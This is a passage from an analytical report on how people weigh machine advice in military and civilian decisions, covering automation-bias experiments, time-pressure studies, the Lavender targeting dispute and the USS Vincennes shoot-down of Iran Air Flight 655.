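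Skill also affected how people used the advice. Those who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, and those who got none right switched more than 25% of the time. The best performers followed a well-tested AI 20% of the time and one still in training 16% of the time, while the worst performers treated the two much alike. People with little trust in AI in general also paid little attention to how well tested this one was. An officer who dislikes the ship's software may be equally unmoved by good test results.

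People switched their answers most often when a well-tested human analyst advised them, but when the adviser was still in training, they followed the AI more readily than the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect more mistakes from a half-trained person than from a half-trained algorithm.

All of these people were responding to how the AI was described. It was right in only about half of the rounds, however well tested it was said to be, and respondents had little chance to discover this because they got feedback on their answers only during practice. Those who relied more on the "extensively tested" AI acted sensibly on what they had been told, but their trust was not calibrated, because it did not follow the AI's actual accuracy. Many also could not have checked the advice themselves, since the average respondent identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly,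 barely better than guessing.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, offering a bonus worth 0.1% of the course marks, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

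The researchers counted mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice. In the harder rounds, one of the identifying features was completely hidden, so nobody could check whether the advice was right.

| | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
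| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. They did so in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make the error. The AI was wrong in about half of the rounds, so the rates roughly double when only those are counted. A regression on those rounds alone, which adjusted for practice scores, attitudes to AI, background in AI, age and sex, put the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These higher figures are the relevant ones for an officer who wants to know how likely she is to follow a mistaken label.

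The figures for rejecting correct advice are almost identical, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever made the cadets less prone to automation bias did not make them less reluctant to follow good advice. But the totals of 516 and 1,592 are about as large as the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and kept her answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

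For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose the AI was right in exactly half of the rounds and first answers were as accurate as in practice. The cadets would have received correct advice in 258 rounds, but it would have contradicted them in only about 59. They kept their answers in 229 of the 258 rounds and switched in 29, or about half of the rounds in which correct advice contradicted them. Correct advice would have contradicted the civilians in about 382 rounds, and they switched in 78, or about a fifth.

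On those assumptions, the cadets were much better than the civilians at accepting corrections, even though the published rates are nearly equal. The assumptions are shaky, since the time limit probably made first answers worse, and a slightly different split between right and wrong advice would change the estimates a good deal. But the 44% certainly does not show that cadets rejected nearly half of the good advice that could have helped them. The same problem undermines the finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

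A cadet who kept a wrong answer against correct advice may have been confident that she had recognised the tail, rather than distrustful of the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate the two. The AI was right only about half of the time, so a cadet who could identify three aircraft in four had no good reason to switch on its advice alone. By the strict definition she was not averse to better advice, because the AI's advice was no better than her own judgement. Her choice is harder to defend in cases where the researchers had told her the AI was well tested, since she had no reason to disbelieve them.

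The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source had been extensively tested as when it was still in training, but whether it was an AI or a person made little difference to them. Neither distinction had a clear effect on the young civilians. The cadets were also more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits but less impressed by its accuracy. Cadets who disagreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points, while civilians who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by about 27 points.

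Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot establish whether West Point's training, which teaches every cadet the basics of AI, explains the cadets' resistance to wrong advice. West Point selects its students, and those who volunteered for the survey may have been unusually interested. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, which gave them better grounds for resisting wrong advice, although a difference remained in the regression after adjusting for practice scores.

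The surveys were also three years apart. The civilians answered in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the cadets in 2025, after years of news about chatbots confidently stating falsehoods. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. They accept that the gap explains some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. In their regression, however, background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, which makes it less likely that familiarity alone produced the cadets' advantage. This result does not support the curve from the earlier study, but the curve remains possible because the regression tested only for a steady rise or fall and covered only young, educated people. A new survey of young civilians would show how much the three years matter.

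### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

People may treat a machine differently when they think its advice could kill someone than when they are identifying a drawing of an aircraft, which has no consequences. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested this in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

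In a study discussed in Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from an AI system than when it came from human intelligence officers. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property), but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky notes that legal and ethical scholars often assume, usually without evidence, that people will approve an AI's targets without scrutiny. He also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

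The experiments therefore count against the idea that soldiers always defer to machines. Whether the participants were right to hold back is a separate question. In the University of Haifa's outline of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers ask whether decision-makers will defer more to AI-generated intelligence or to human assessments. Comparing approval rates can answer that, but it cannot separate correct rejections from wrong ones. To do that, the researchers would need to specify which targets were genuine and which were mistaken, then count how often participants rejected each kind.

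The participants' greater caution about harmful strikes illustrates the difficulty, because a commander with no prejudice against machines could behave the same way. Suppose she believes that analysts are right about 90% of targets and the software about 85%. The odds that a target is genuine are then 9 to 1 if an analyst proposed it and about 5.7 to 1 if the software did. If a mistaken strike would be twice as bad as letting a genuine target go, she should approve both. If it would be seven times as bad, because many civilians live nearby, she should approve only the analyst's target. She would look averse to algorithms only when collateral damage was high, and she would be right if her estimates were right. If the software was more accurate than the analysts, the same behaviour would be a serious mistake.

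The effect of added information is equally hard to judge. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. That would be an improvement if participants approved more of the genuine targets and still rejected the mistaken ones. But in medical experiments, explanations have sometimes made people more likely to accept wrong advice, and a targeting officer could likewise be persuaded by a detailed explanation of a mistaken target. Testing for this would require giving participants well-explained recommendations that were wrong.

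What an officer prefers in an experiment also differs somewhat from what she does at a headquarters with standing procedures. Early press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases for suspected combatants, described operators deciding on strikes within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that those reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If commanders set such a level, an individual officer's doubts may have little influence on what she approves. Her superiors can write rules that place too much trust in a machine, even if she trusts it too little.

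A high rejection rate also does not keep the number of mistaken strikes low if the software proposes enough targets. To illustrate the difference in scale, Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. Suppose that 5% of the proposals from each source are mistaken. If officers approved every human proposal, they would make five mistaken strikes a year. If aversion to the software led them to reject 90% of its 18,250 annual proposals at random, they would still make about 91.

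### Judges whose overrides were scored

Civilian courts provide some of the best evidence on whether people override machines at the right moments. In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another offence before trial, and recommends whether to release or detain them. The judge can override the recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured whether judges who overrode it made more accurate decisions than the algorithm would have.

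It is hard to score a judge's decisions because nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The same problem arises when an officer shoots down an unidentified contact far out at sea. The researchers got round it because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, and the researchers used the behaviour of those defendants to estimate the risk that the strict judges were avoiding.

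When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm did not have, like Meehl's broken leg, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. A naval officer would overreact in this way if, the week after a missile hit another ship, they doubted every label of "friendly".

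The bail hearings show that an average can hide a skilled minority, though battle is different and the share of naval officers who can improve on a ship's software may not be one in ten. If a navy measured only the average effect of its officers' overrides, it might take the power to override away from everyone, including the few who used it well. It might also give everyone more of that power if it heard only about the successes.

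Finding the skilled few would take a lot of data. An officer whose overrides are right half the time has about a 6% chance of being right in at least 14 of her next 20 by luck alone. Among 100 such officers, about six would therefore look talented, and a navy that promoted them for it would find that their later overrides were still right only about half the time. Many real tracks are never definitely identified, so an officer could need years at sea to collect even 20 overrides that can be scored.

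### Doctors and drug warnings

Hospitals have more data, because prescribing software constantly issues warnings and doctors reject many of them. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, studied about 157,000 warnings. Doctors overrode 53% of them. Reviewers examined a sample of the overrides and judged that, on average, 53% were appropriate.

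The averages combine kinds of warning with very different results. Doctors overrode drug-allergy warnings and warnings about patients with poor kidney function at almost the same rate (77% and 78%), but the reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides.

A likely explanation is that the doctor often knows more than the computer about an allergy. The patient may have taken the drug last year without trouble, or the record may list an upset stomach as an allergy. For kidney function, the software uses a laboratory result and a dosing rule, and the doctor seldom has better information. The reviewers applied criteria for good prescribing rather than counting patients who came to harm, so these figures are weaker evidence than a record of outcomes. They still suggest that a navy should score overrides separately for each kind of recommendation.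 An officer might be right to reject labels based on a missing IFF reply, because she knows which friendly aircraft have faulty equipment, but wrong to reject labels based on measured speed and height.

Professionals can also misuse good advice without rejecting it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists read scans with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently do so, even though the AI was capable. This was because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions, and treated the two as separate evidence although both came largely from the same image.

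Treating the radiologist's and the AI's readings as separate evidence ignores correlated error, since the same misleading shadow on a scan may fool both. The clinical history helped because it did not come from the scan. Likewise, an officer may contribute most by bringing in information from outside the radar, such as a radio call or the airline timetable.

### What happens when people and machines work together

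*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, each of which measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. It was concentrated in decision tasks, such as classifying an image, while people and AI did better together at creating content.

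Adding the AI usually helped when people alone outperformed it, but when the AI was better, adding people usually made the result worse. This may be because people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine is wrong, while people who are worse than the machine have trouble knowing when to overrule it. If so, the officer's veto grows more likely to do harm as the software becomes better than she is, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on hunches.

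The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then, so human involvement probably now lowers average accuracy on more tasks. But average accuracy weights all errors equally, and a navy might accept a small loss of accuracy in return for an officer who occasionally prevents the destruction of an airliner. Many of the experiments also gave people no information that the AI had not already analysed, so the results apply less to an officer who can hear the radio than to one who can see only the software's display.

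### What nobody has measured

Together, the experiments show that military people neither obey nor reject machine advice automatically. The West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice, and the Israeli personnel trusted the AI less than they trusted human analysts. The studies that scored overrides suggest that most people override the machine at the wrong times, and that those who override it well usually have information the machine lacks.

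None of these studies tested experienced air-defence officers on cases with known answers. The cadets were about 22 and had not yet served as officers. An officer with fifteen years at sea might do better because she has learned what normal traffic looks like. She might also do worse, as did the national security professionals who discounted a good algorithm. The judges were experienced professionals too, so their results are a reason not to assume that seniority makes someone better at deciding when to reject machine advice.

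None of the participants was in danger. The cadets had as little as seven seconds for each aircraft, but they risked only getting a picture wrong. Fear could make an officer more attentive, or it could make her seize on the first interpretation that fits. An officer also has more at stake personally than a judge, because she may die if she wrongly rejects a label of "hostile", whereas wrongly releasing a defendant does not usually put the judge in danger.

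Researchers also haven't tested whether people's hunches about machine advice are right. The people in the aircraft experiments gave an answer and then kept or changed it, but before they decided, nobody asked them whether the AI's advice felt wrong. Someone who kept her answer may have strongly sensed that the AI was mistaken, seen the wing clearly, or had no interest in the task. The judges and doctors could have had explicit reasons, hunches or both. We therefore still don't know how often military officers have true or false hunches.

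A navy could measure officers' hunches ashore, while crews practise on recorded tracks, by asking officers to press a button whenever a label feels wrong, before they check anything. With 100 wrong labels, it could estimate the share that provoke a hunch to within about 10 percentage points. Measuring false hunches would take many more trials, because an officer who doubts only one correct label in 100 would produce about ten false hunches in 1,000 correct labels. One officer would need about nine hours to judge all 1,100 tracks at 30 seconds each. Twenty officers could split the tracks and finish in under half an hour, but the navy would then learn only their average. If officers differ as much as the judges did, that average would describe very few of them.

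## What time pressure does to the chance of a correct override

People generally make more mistakes when they hurry, a pattern psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. A navy that tested its officers ashore with 30 seconds per track would therefore still not know how well they judge labels in five seconds. The usual explanation for the trade-off also predicts that a machine's label will influence an officer more the less time she has.

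### Why a deadline favours the machine's answer

In an evidence-accumulation model, a person gradually collects noisy evidence and decides when the balance reaches a threshold. A high threshold makes her slow and accurate, and a deadline forces her to lower it. If she leans towards one answer from the start, she needs less evidence to choose it. A small lean matters much more when the threshold is low.

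Suppose each glance at a track points to the right identification two times in three. An officer with time to spare decides once one answer is four glances ahead of the other. She counts the software's label as one glance in its favor, so she accepts it once supporting glances outnumber opposing ones by three, and overrides it once opposing glances outnumber supporting ones by five. If the label is wrong, she overrides it 88% of the time, after about 12 glances on average.

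Now suppose a deadline makes her settle for a lead of two glances. With the same head start, a single supporting glance can be enough for her to accept the label, but she needs a lead of three opposing glances to override it. She decides after three or four glances on average and overrides the wrong label 53% of the time. Without the head start, hurrying would have reduced her success rate only from 94% to 80%.

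She also rejects more correct labels when she hurries. These are her results over 1,000 recommendations from the software that is right 95% of the time:

| | With time to spare | In a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels she overrides, out of 50 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct labels she overrides, out of 950 | 26 | 63 |
| Share of her overrides that are correct | 63% | 30% |

The software alone makes 50 errors. The unhurried officer reduces the total to about 32, but the hurried one raises it to more than 85 and would do better to accept every label. People who follow a machine more under time pressure are therefore not necessarily biased. The officer in this example trusts the label too little. The label is right 19 times in 20 and each glance only doubles the odds, so glances against the label must outnumber those for it by more than four before it is probably wrong.

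The model assumes that every glance brings new evidence. If a faulty radar produced the wrong label and she keeps looking at the same radar, extra time will only make her surer of the wrong answer. She may also not look at all. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) used a computational model to examine how far people in an air traffic control task treated an aid as an adviser, and how far it simply triggered their response.

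### Deadlines, stress and workload

A deadline leaves less time for checking. In battle, it usually comes with stress and several other tasks, and these pressures affect a hunch in different ways.

An experienced officer may need only a second or two to feel that a track looks wrong, so a short deadline should leave recognition fairly intact. But she loses the chance to check the track's altitude, and without that check a weak hunch is seldom worth acting on.

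Stress can narrow attention, and *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which it also reduced vigilance and working memory. An officer under stress may still recognise a pattern in the track she is watching, but she is more likely to miss a cue elsewhere, such as a radio call from a returning helicopter. If she expects an attack, she may also mistake the few cues she notices for signs of one.

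A heavy workload can prevent recognition altogether, because the officer may never look at the track. On HMS *Gloucester*, Riley could sense that a contact had appeared too far from the coast only because he had been watching the coast. An officer dealing with a dozen tracks and two radio circuits might have three minutes before she must fire but spend only four seconds on the track that matters.

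Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, tested 40 military aircrew in a virtual-reality cockpit. A simulated drone proposed targets while the aircrew flew low over terrain. For each target, they had up to ten seconds to decide whether a statement correctly described its position relative to a landmark. Half of the statements were wrong, and the aircrew misjudged about half of all the statements, which is no better than guessing. The experiment did not test them without the flying, so the judgment may have been too hard even without it.

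Practice helped. Eighteen of the aircrew spent 45 minutes making 160 similar judgments and were given the right answer after each. In the cockpit the next day, their error rate fell from 48% to 25%, while the untrained group's fell from 51% to 43%. The trained crews also answered about a second faster than the untrained crews. Such training takes no time from an engagement, but the crews practised one narrow spatial task and might do no better on a different one.

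### Experiments that shorten the clock

Swaroop and colleagues found the clearest rise in over-reliance. They had 316 people use logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a usable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants had no timer, while others saw a 60-second countdown for each patient, which they could exceed.

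When the recommendation appeared along with the question, people agreed with 41% of wrong or inferior recommendations without time pressure and 59% under time pressure. When they had to answer before seeing the recommendation, the figure rose less, from 36% to 44%. But under time pressure, answering first took 55 seconds per patient, compared with 41 seconds when the recommendation appeared with the question.

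The hurried people still did well overall. Those who saw the AI's recommendation first nearly halved their time and scored 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.77 for people without time pressure. Without AI, time pressure lowered scores from 0.66 to 0.51. Following the AI quickly mostly worked well because it was usually right and about half of its poor recommendations were still usable, but an officer who fires at a mislabelled airliner has no partly acceptable outcome.

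An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, produced no significant rise in over-reliance. Each person alternated between blocks with and without time pressure, and those who had worked under time pressure kept hurrying after it was removed. If sailors behave the same way, crews who train mainly under time pressure may rush decisions at sea that could wait.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people use automated advice to choose simulated uncrewed vehicles for missions. People given 12 seconds to decide caught fewer of the automation's errors than people given 25, according to Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* reports that people looking for targets in images from a simulated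 drone depended more on an automated aid when pressed for time.

Other results conflict with these. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had the 28 pathology experts make half of their estimates of tumour-cell percentages under time pressure. They found that time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct estimates for wrong advice more often, but it did make the resulting errors larger. Time pressure also increased the influence of the AI's figure on the experts' answers, though their own earlier estimates still had slightly more influence.

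Soldiers have not shown a clear effect either. Salatino and colleagues had 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy decide whether a drone should attack, with either 15 or 4 seconds for each decision. They report that the time limit did not affect how often participants attacked. Participants felt slightly less responsible for four-second decisions, and less responsible when an AI advised them. *Split-Second Decisions* describes a similar experiment with military cadets and officers in which the AI's advice was sometimes obviously wrong. The AI made participants more likely to choose wrongly, but time pressure did not increase this effect. People may need only a moment to recognise an obvious error, so this result does not show that an officer in a hurry would catch a subtle one.

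Part of the conflict may come from when people see the advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people gave their own answer before seeing an AI's advice. When they had less time to reconsider, they usually relied on the AI less. The accumulation model can explain this, because a hurried person's final answer tends to stay close to her starting point. She starts near the machine's answer if she sees its label first, and near her own if she has already judged the track.

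Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, had people look for forbidden objects in X-rays of luggage, with 4.5 or 9 seconds for each bag. When the aid gave its advice before people inspected the bag, the shorter time harmed performance as much as it did for people with no aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time harmed only people with no aid. In both cases, people and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone.

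People can perform well under time pressure while checking little, as long as the aid they use is right. In a later experiment on medical-style images, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey found that an aid protected people's performance from time pressure, but people searched less and followed the aid without checking thoroughly. *The Perils of Automation Bias* (Chierici, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Dudek and Schulte as finding that people often copy wrong recommendations when making time-sensitive decisions. This does not show that time pressure causes the copying, because Skitka's students followed most of an aid's wrong instructions in an ordinary laboratory task.

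### How long people actually have

Military decisions allow very different amounts of time, which affects what a person can contribute. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a proposal from an American advocacy group, gives figures for the fastest: systems that protect a vehicle from rockets act in milliseconds, ships with the Aegis system can go from detection to engagement in seconds, and a Patriot operator in one 2003 incident had less than ten seconds. For nuclear warning, *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) puts the time from launch to impact at under 30 minutes.

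| Decision | Typical time | What sets the limit | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a rocket aimed at a vehicle | Milliseconds | Physics | Switch the system on or off beforehand |
| Ground-based missile defence | Seconds | Mostly physics | Recognise a familiar pattern |
| Naval air defence | Seconds to a few minutes | Speed of the threat and range of detection | Recognise, and perhaps make one or two checks |
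| Nuclear warning | Under 30 minutes | Flight time, and plans for retaliation | Compare separate sensors |
| Deliberate targeting | Often hours or days | Mostly the commander's choice | Consult records and other analysts |

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish "inherent" shortages of time, as in nuclear warning, from "induced" ones, which commanders create by making people keep pace with a machine. The distinction is useful, but even an inherent deadline can depend on earlier choices. A missile's flight time limits the decision to fire back only if a country means to fire before the missile lands. Soviet forces in 1983 planned to wait for explosions, so Petrov's leaders had more time than his screen suggested. Similarly, a captain who sails close to a hostile coast gives up some warning time.

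### The twenty-second dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation of an induced shortage of time concerns the Israeli system Lavender. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an account of the system by anonymous intelligence officers. According to Amoroso and colleagues, one officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male. The magazines also reported that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

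The Israeli military rejected this description in a statement to *The Guardian* in April 2024. It denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. In December 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that senior Israeli officers had argued about whether the recommendations of the military's AI systems received enough scrutiny. That report supports the general concern but does not confirm the 20-second figure, and Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports of such quick decisions.

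The magazine's account and the military's could both be partly true. A rule requiring an independent examination does not show how long officers spent on one, and an anonymous officer's description may not apply to every unit. Records of when each recommendation appeared and when someone approved it would do more to settle the matter than further statements from either side.

If the +972 account is accurate, the shortage of time was only part of the problem. Checking that a target was male would catch an error only if Lavender had marked a woman. It would miss every man marked by mistake, even if the analyst spent ten minutes on it. An experienced officer might learn a good deal about an aircraft track in 20 seconds, but an analyst looking at an unfamiliar name has much less to recognise.

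Allowing more time for each review would have required few officers. Amoroso and colleagues quote an earlier +972 report on another Israeli system, Gospel, in which a source said that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. At 20 seconds each, 100 reviews take 33 minutes. One officer working an eight-hour day could spend nearly five minutes on each, and ten officers could spend 48 minutes. For a longer list, commanders could assign more officers or leave some names for another day.

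According to the same report, officers felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. This would lower their thresholds just as an approaching missile would, though no physical event forced them to hurry. A commander could justify quick decisions about particular people who are about to move or attack, because some targets are fleeting and a militant left alone today may attack tomorrow, but this is a poor reason to rush a whole list. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice violated the legal duty to take precautions before an attack, but their conclusion depends on the disputed account being true.

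In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Buying time

Commanders who have chosen the tempo can slow down or add reviewers. When an incoming missile sets the deadline, one suggestion for gaining time is to have AI process the sensor data faster. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that this would help in nuclear warning, because people would need extra time to verify the AI's output, especially if they could not see how it had reached its conclusion. An AI that saved two minutes but took three to verify would leave leaders with less time to decide. But alarms from existing systems also need checking, as Petrov's did, so AI would still save time if its alarms took no longer to verify than theirs.

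ARI proposes a minimum delay of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. It bases the figure mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of what was happening, and their understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. The rule would exempt defences against incoming munitions, and commanders could waive it when necessary.

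Five seconds may be enough for an officer to notice something odd, but it is seldom enough to check it. Hurault's aircrew averaged almost eight seconds a judgment before their training and still did no better than guessing. ARI acknowledges that the Patriot operator's window of almost ten seconds was too short to prevent the mistake, and that its rule would not fix this problem. A delay also does not make officers look at the evidence, and one who has learned that the software is almost always right may wait for the button to unlock without checking anything.

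The strongest objection to a pause is that delay can be fatal when the threat is real. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how many mistaken shots it prevents, how many more attackers get through, and how bad each outcome is. Suppose 5% of "hostile" labels are wrong, and five more seconds would let the officer catch half of those errors. In 100 engagements, the pause would prevent 2.5 mistaken shots. If it also reduced the chance of stopping a real attacker by one percentage point, about one more attacker would get through, and the pause would be worthwhile unless letting an attacker through was more than about two and a half times as bad as a mistaken shot. If it reduced the chance by 20 points, 19 more would get through, and a mistaken shot would have to be almost eight times as bad as letting an attacker through to justify the pause.

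Exempting incoming munitions from the pause answers the objection only if the ship's systems identify them correctly. If the software labels a returning jet as a missile, the exemption removes the pause in a case where the officer needs it. The crew of USS *Gettysburg* mistook American jets for missiles in this way. A rule based on distance might work better. It would require a pause only while the ship would still have time for a second shot, and let the officer fire at once when the target was closer.

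Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes moving the decision to a quieter time through "advance control directives", which authorise actions beforehand instead of in real time. Before entering dangerous waters, for instance, a captain could spend an hour with lawyers and pilots deciding which contacts the ship may engage without further approval and which always need a second source of identification. A tired officer can follow such a directive in seconds, without relying on a hunch. But the people who write it have to foresee the situation. A directive that protects only climbing aircraft on an airline route would not protect a friendly jet descending towards its carrier.

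## Three shoot-downs in which human judgment failed

In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a friendly jet. Investigators have reconstructed that decision, and earlier ones by the crew of USS *Vincennes* in 1988 and by Patriot missile crews in 2003, in far more detail than Petrov's. Each time, people had the authority to hold fire but fired at an airliner or a friendly aircraft. Their equipment misled them in different ways, and hardly at all in 1988.

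### USS *Vincennes*, 3 July 1988

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas. Airlines shared that airfield with the Iranian air force. Seven minutes after takeoff, the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship's Aegis combat system recorded on tape what the radar measured and which buttons the operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and his *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the tapes with what the crew had reported.

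| | What the tapes recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing all the way, to 13,500 feet | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100 |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Course | Inside the airway, about three miles from its centre line | Veering into an attack position |

Only military aircraft send IFF replies in Mode II. Airliners use Mode III, though military aircraft can use it too. The crew had information that Iranian F-14 fighters used Mode II with the code 1100.

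The Mode II reply was probably genuine but came from another aircraft. The sailor responsible for identification selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas. His equipment queried a fixed area instead of following the track, so it kept querying the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The weather that morning carried radio signals unusually far, and a military aircraft on the ground probably answered. He saw the reply and announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put the label "F-14" beside the track on one of the large screens. The tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the senior officers, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but he still became convinced that it was an F-14.

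The same man then reported that the aircraft was descending, although his console should have shown it climbing. By the end he was reportedly yelling. Medical specialists whom Fogarty consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts the data to fit. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations. The coordinator may have called out only the range, which listeners mistook for altitude, or he may have confused range with altitude on his console. The aircraft was then about eleven miles away, so a call of "eleven, ten, nine" could have sounded like a descent from 11,000 feet.

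Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but they may not have reached that view independently. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at a range of six miles. The airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first wrongly announced that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

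The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday, and Iranian jets had taken off during a sea battle in April. American ships in the region had also made 150 radio challenges to aircraft in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

But crews challenge the aircraft that already worry them, so those figures are a poor guide to aircraft in general. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, and ten were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day. The crew had the timetable, and the identification operator looked at it when the track appeared. An aircraft climbing along an airway half an hour after a scheduled departure was much more likely to be a late airliner than the record of challenges suggested.

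The aircraft's failure to answer the ship's warnings was also weak evidence that it was hostile, since an attacker would have stayed silent but an airliner might have too. Some warnings went out on a military distress frequency and others on the international one, and none made clear which aircraft it was for. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the international frequency because he was busy with air traffic control during the climb.

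Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on his air-warfare adviser. The adviser trusted his colleagues too much. He relied on their shouted reports rather than the console in front of him, which showed that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he had found reliable.

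When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers's adviser asked to engage it, but Rogers refused because the ship had detected no fighter radar. One officer had noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The reports of a descent began only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. By then he had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, said Rogers had less than a minute to make his final decision.

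Eighteen miles away, the captain of the frigate USS *Sides* was tracking the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. He based this on its course relative to his ship, the F-14's capability against ships, the lack of radar emissions, and precedent. Two of his operators recalled identifying it as a pilgrim flight and telling an officer, who did not remember hearing this. The captain's judgment was correct, and another officer could have checked his reasons. His task was also easier because he was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

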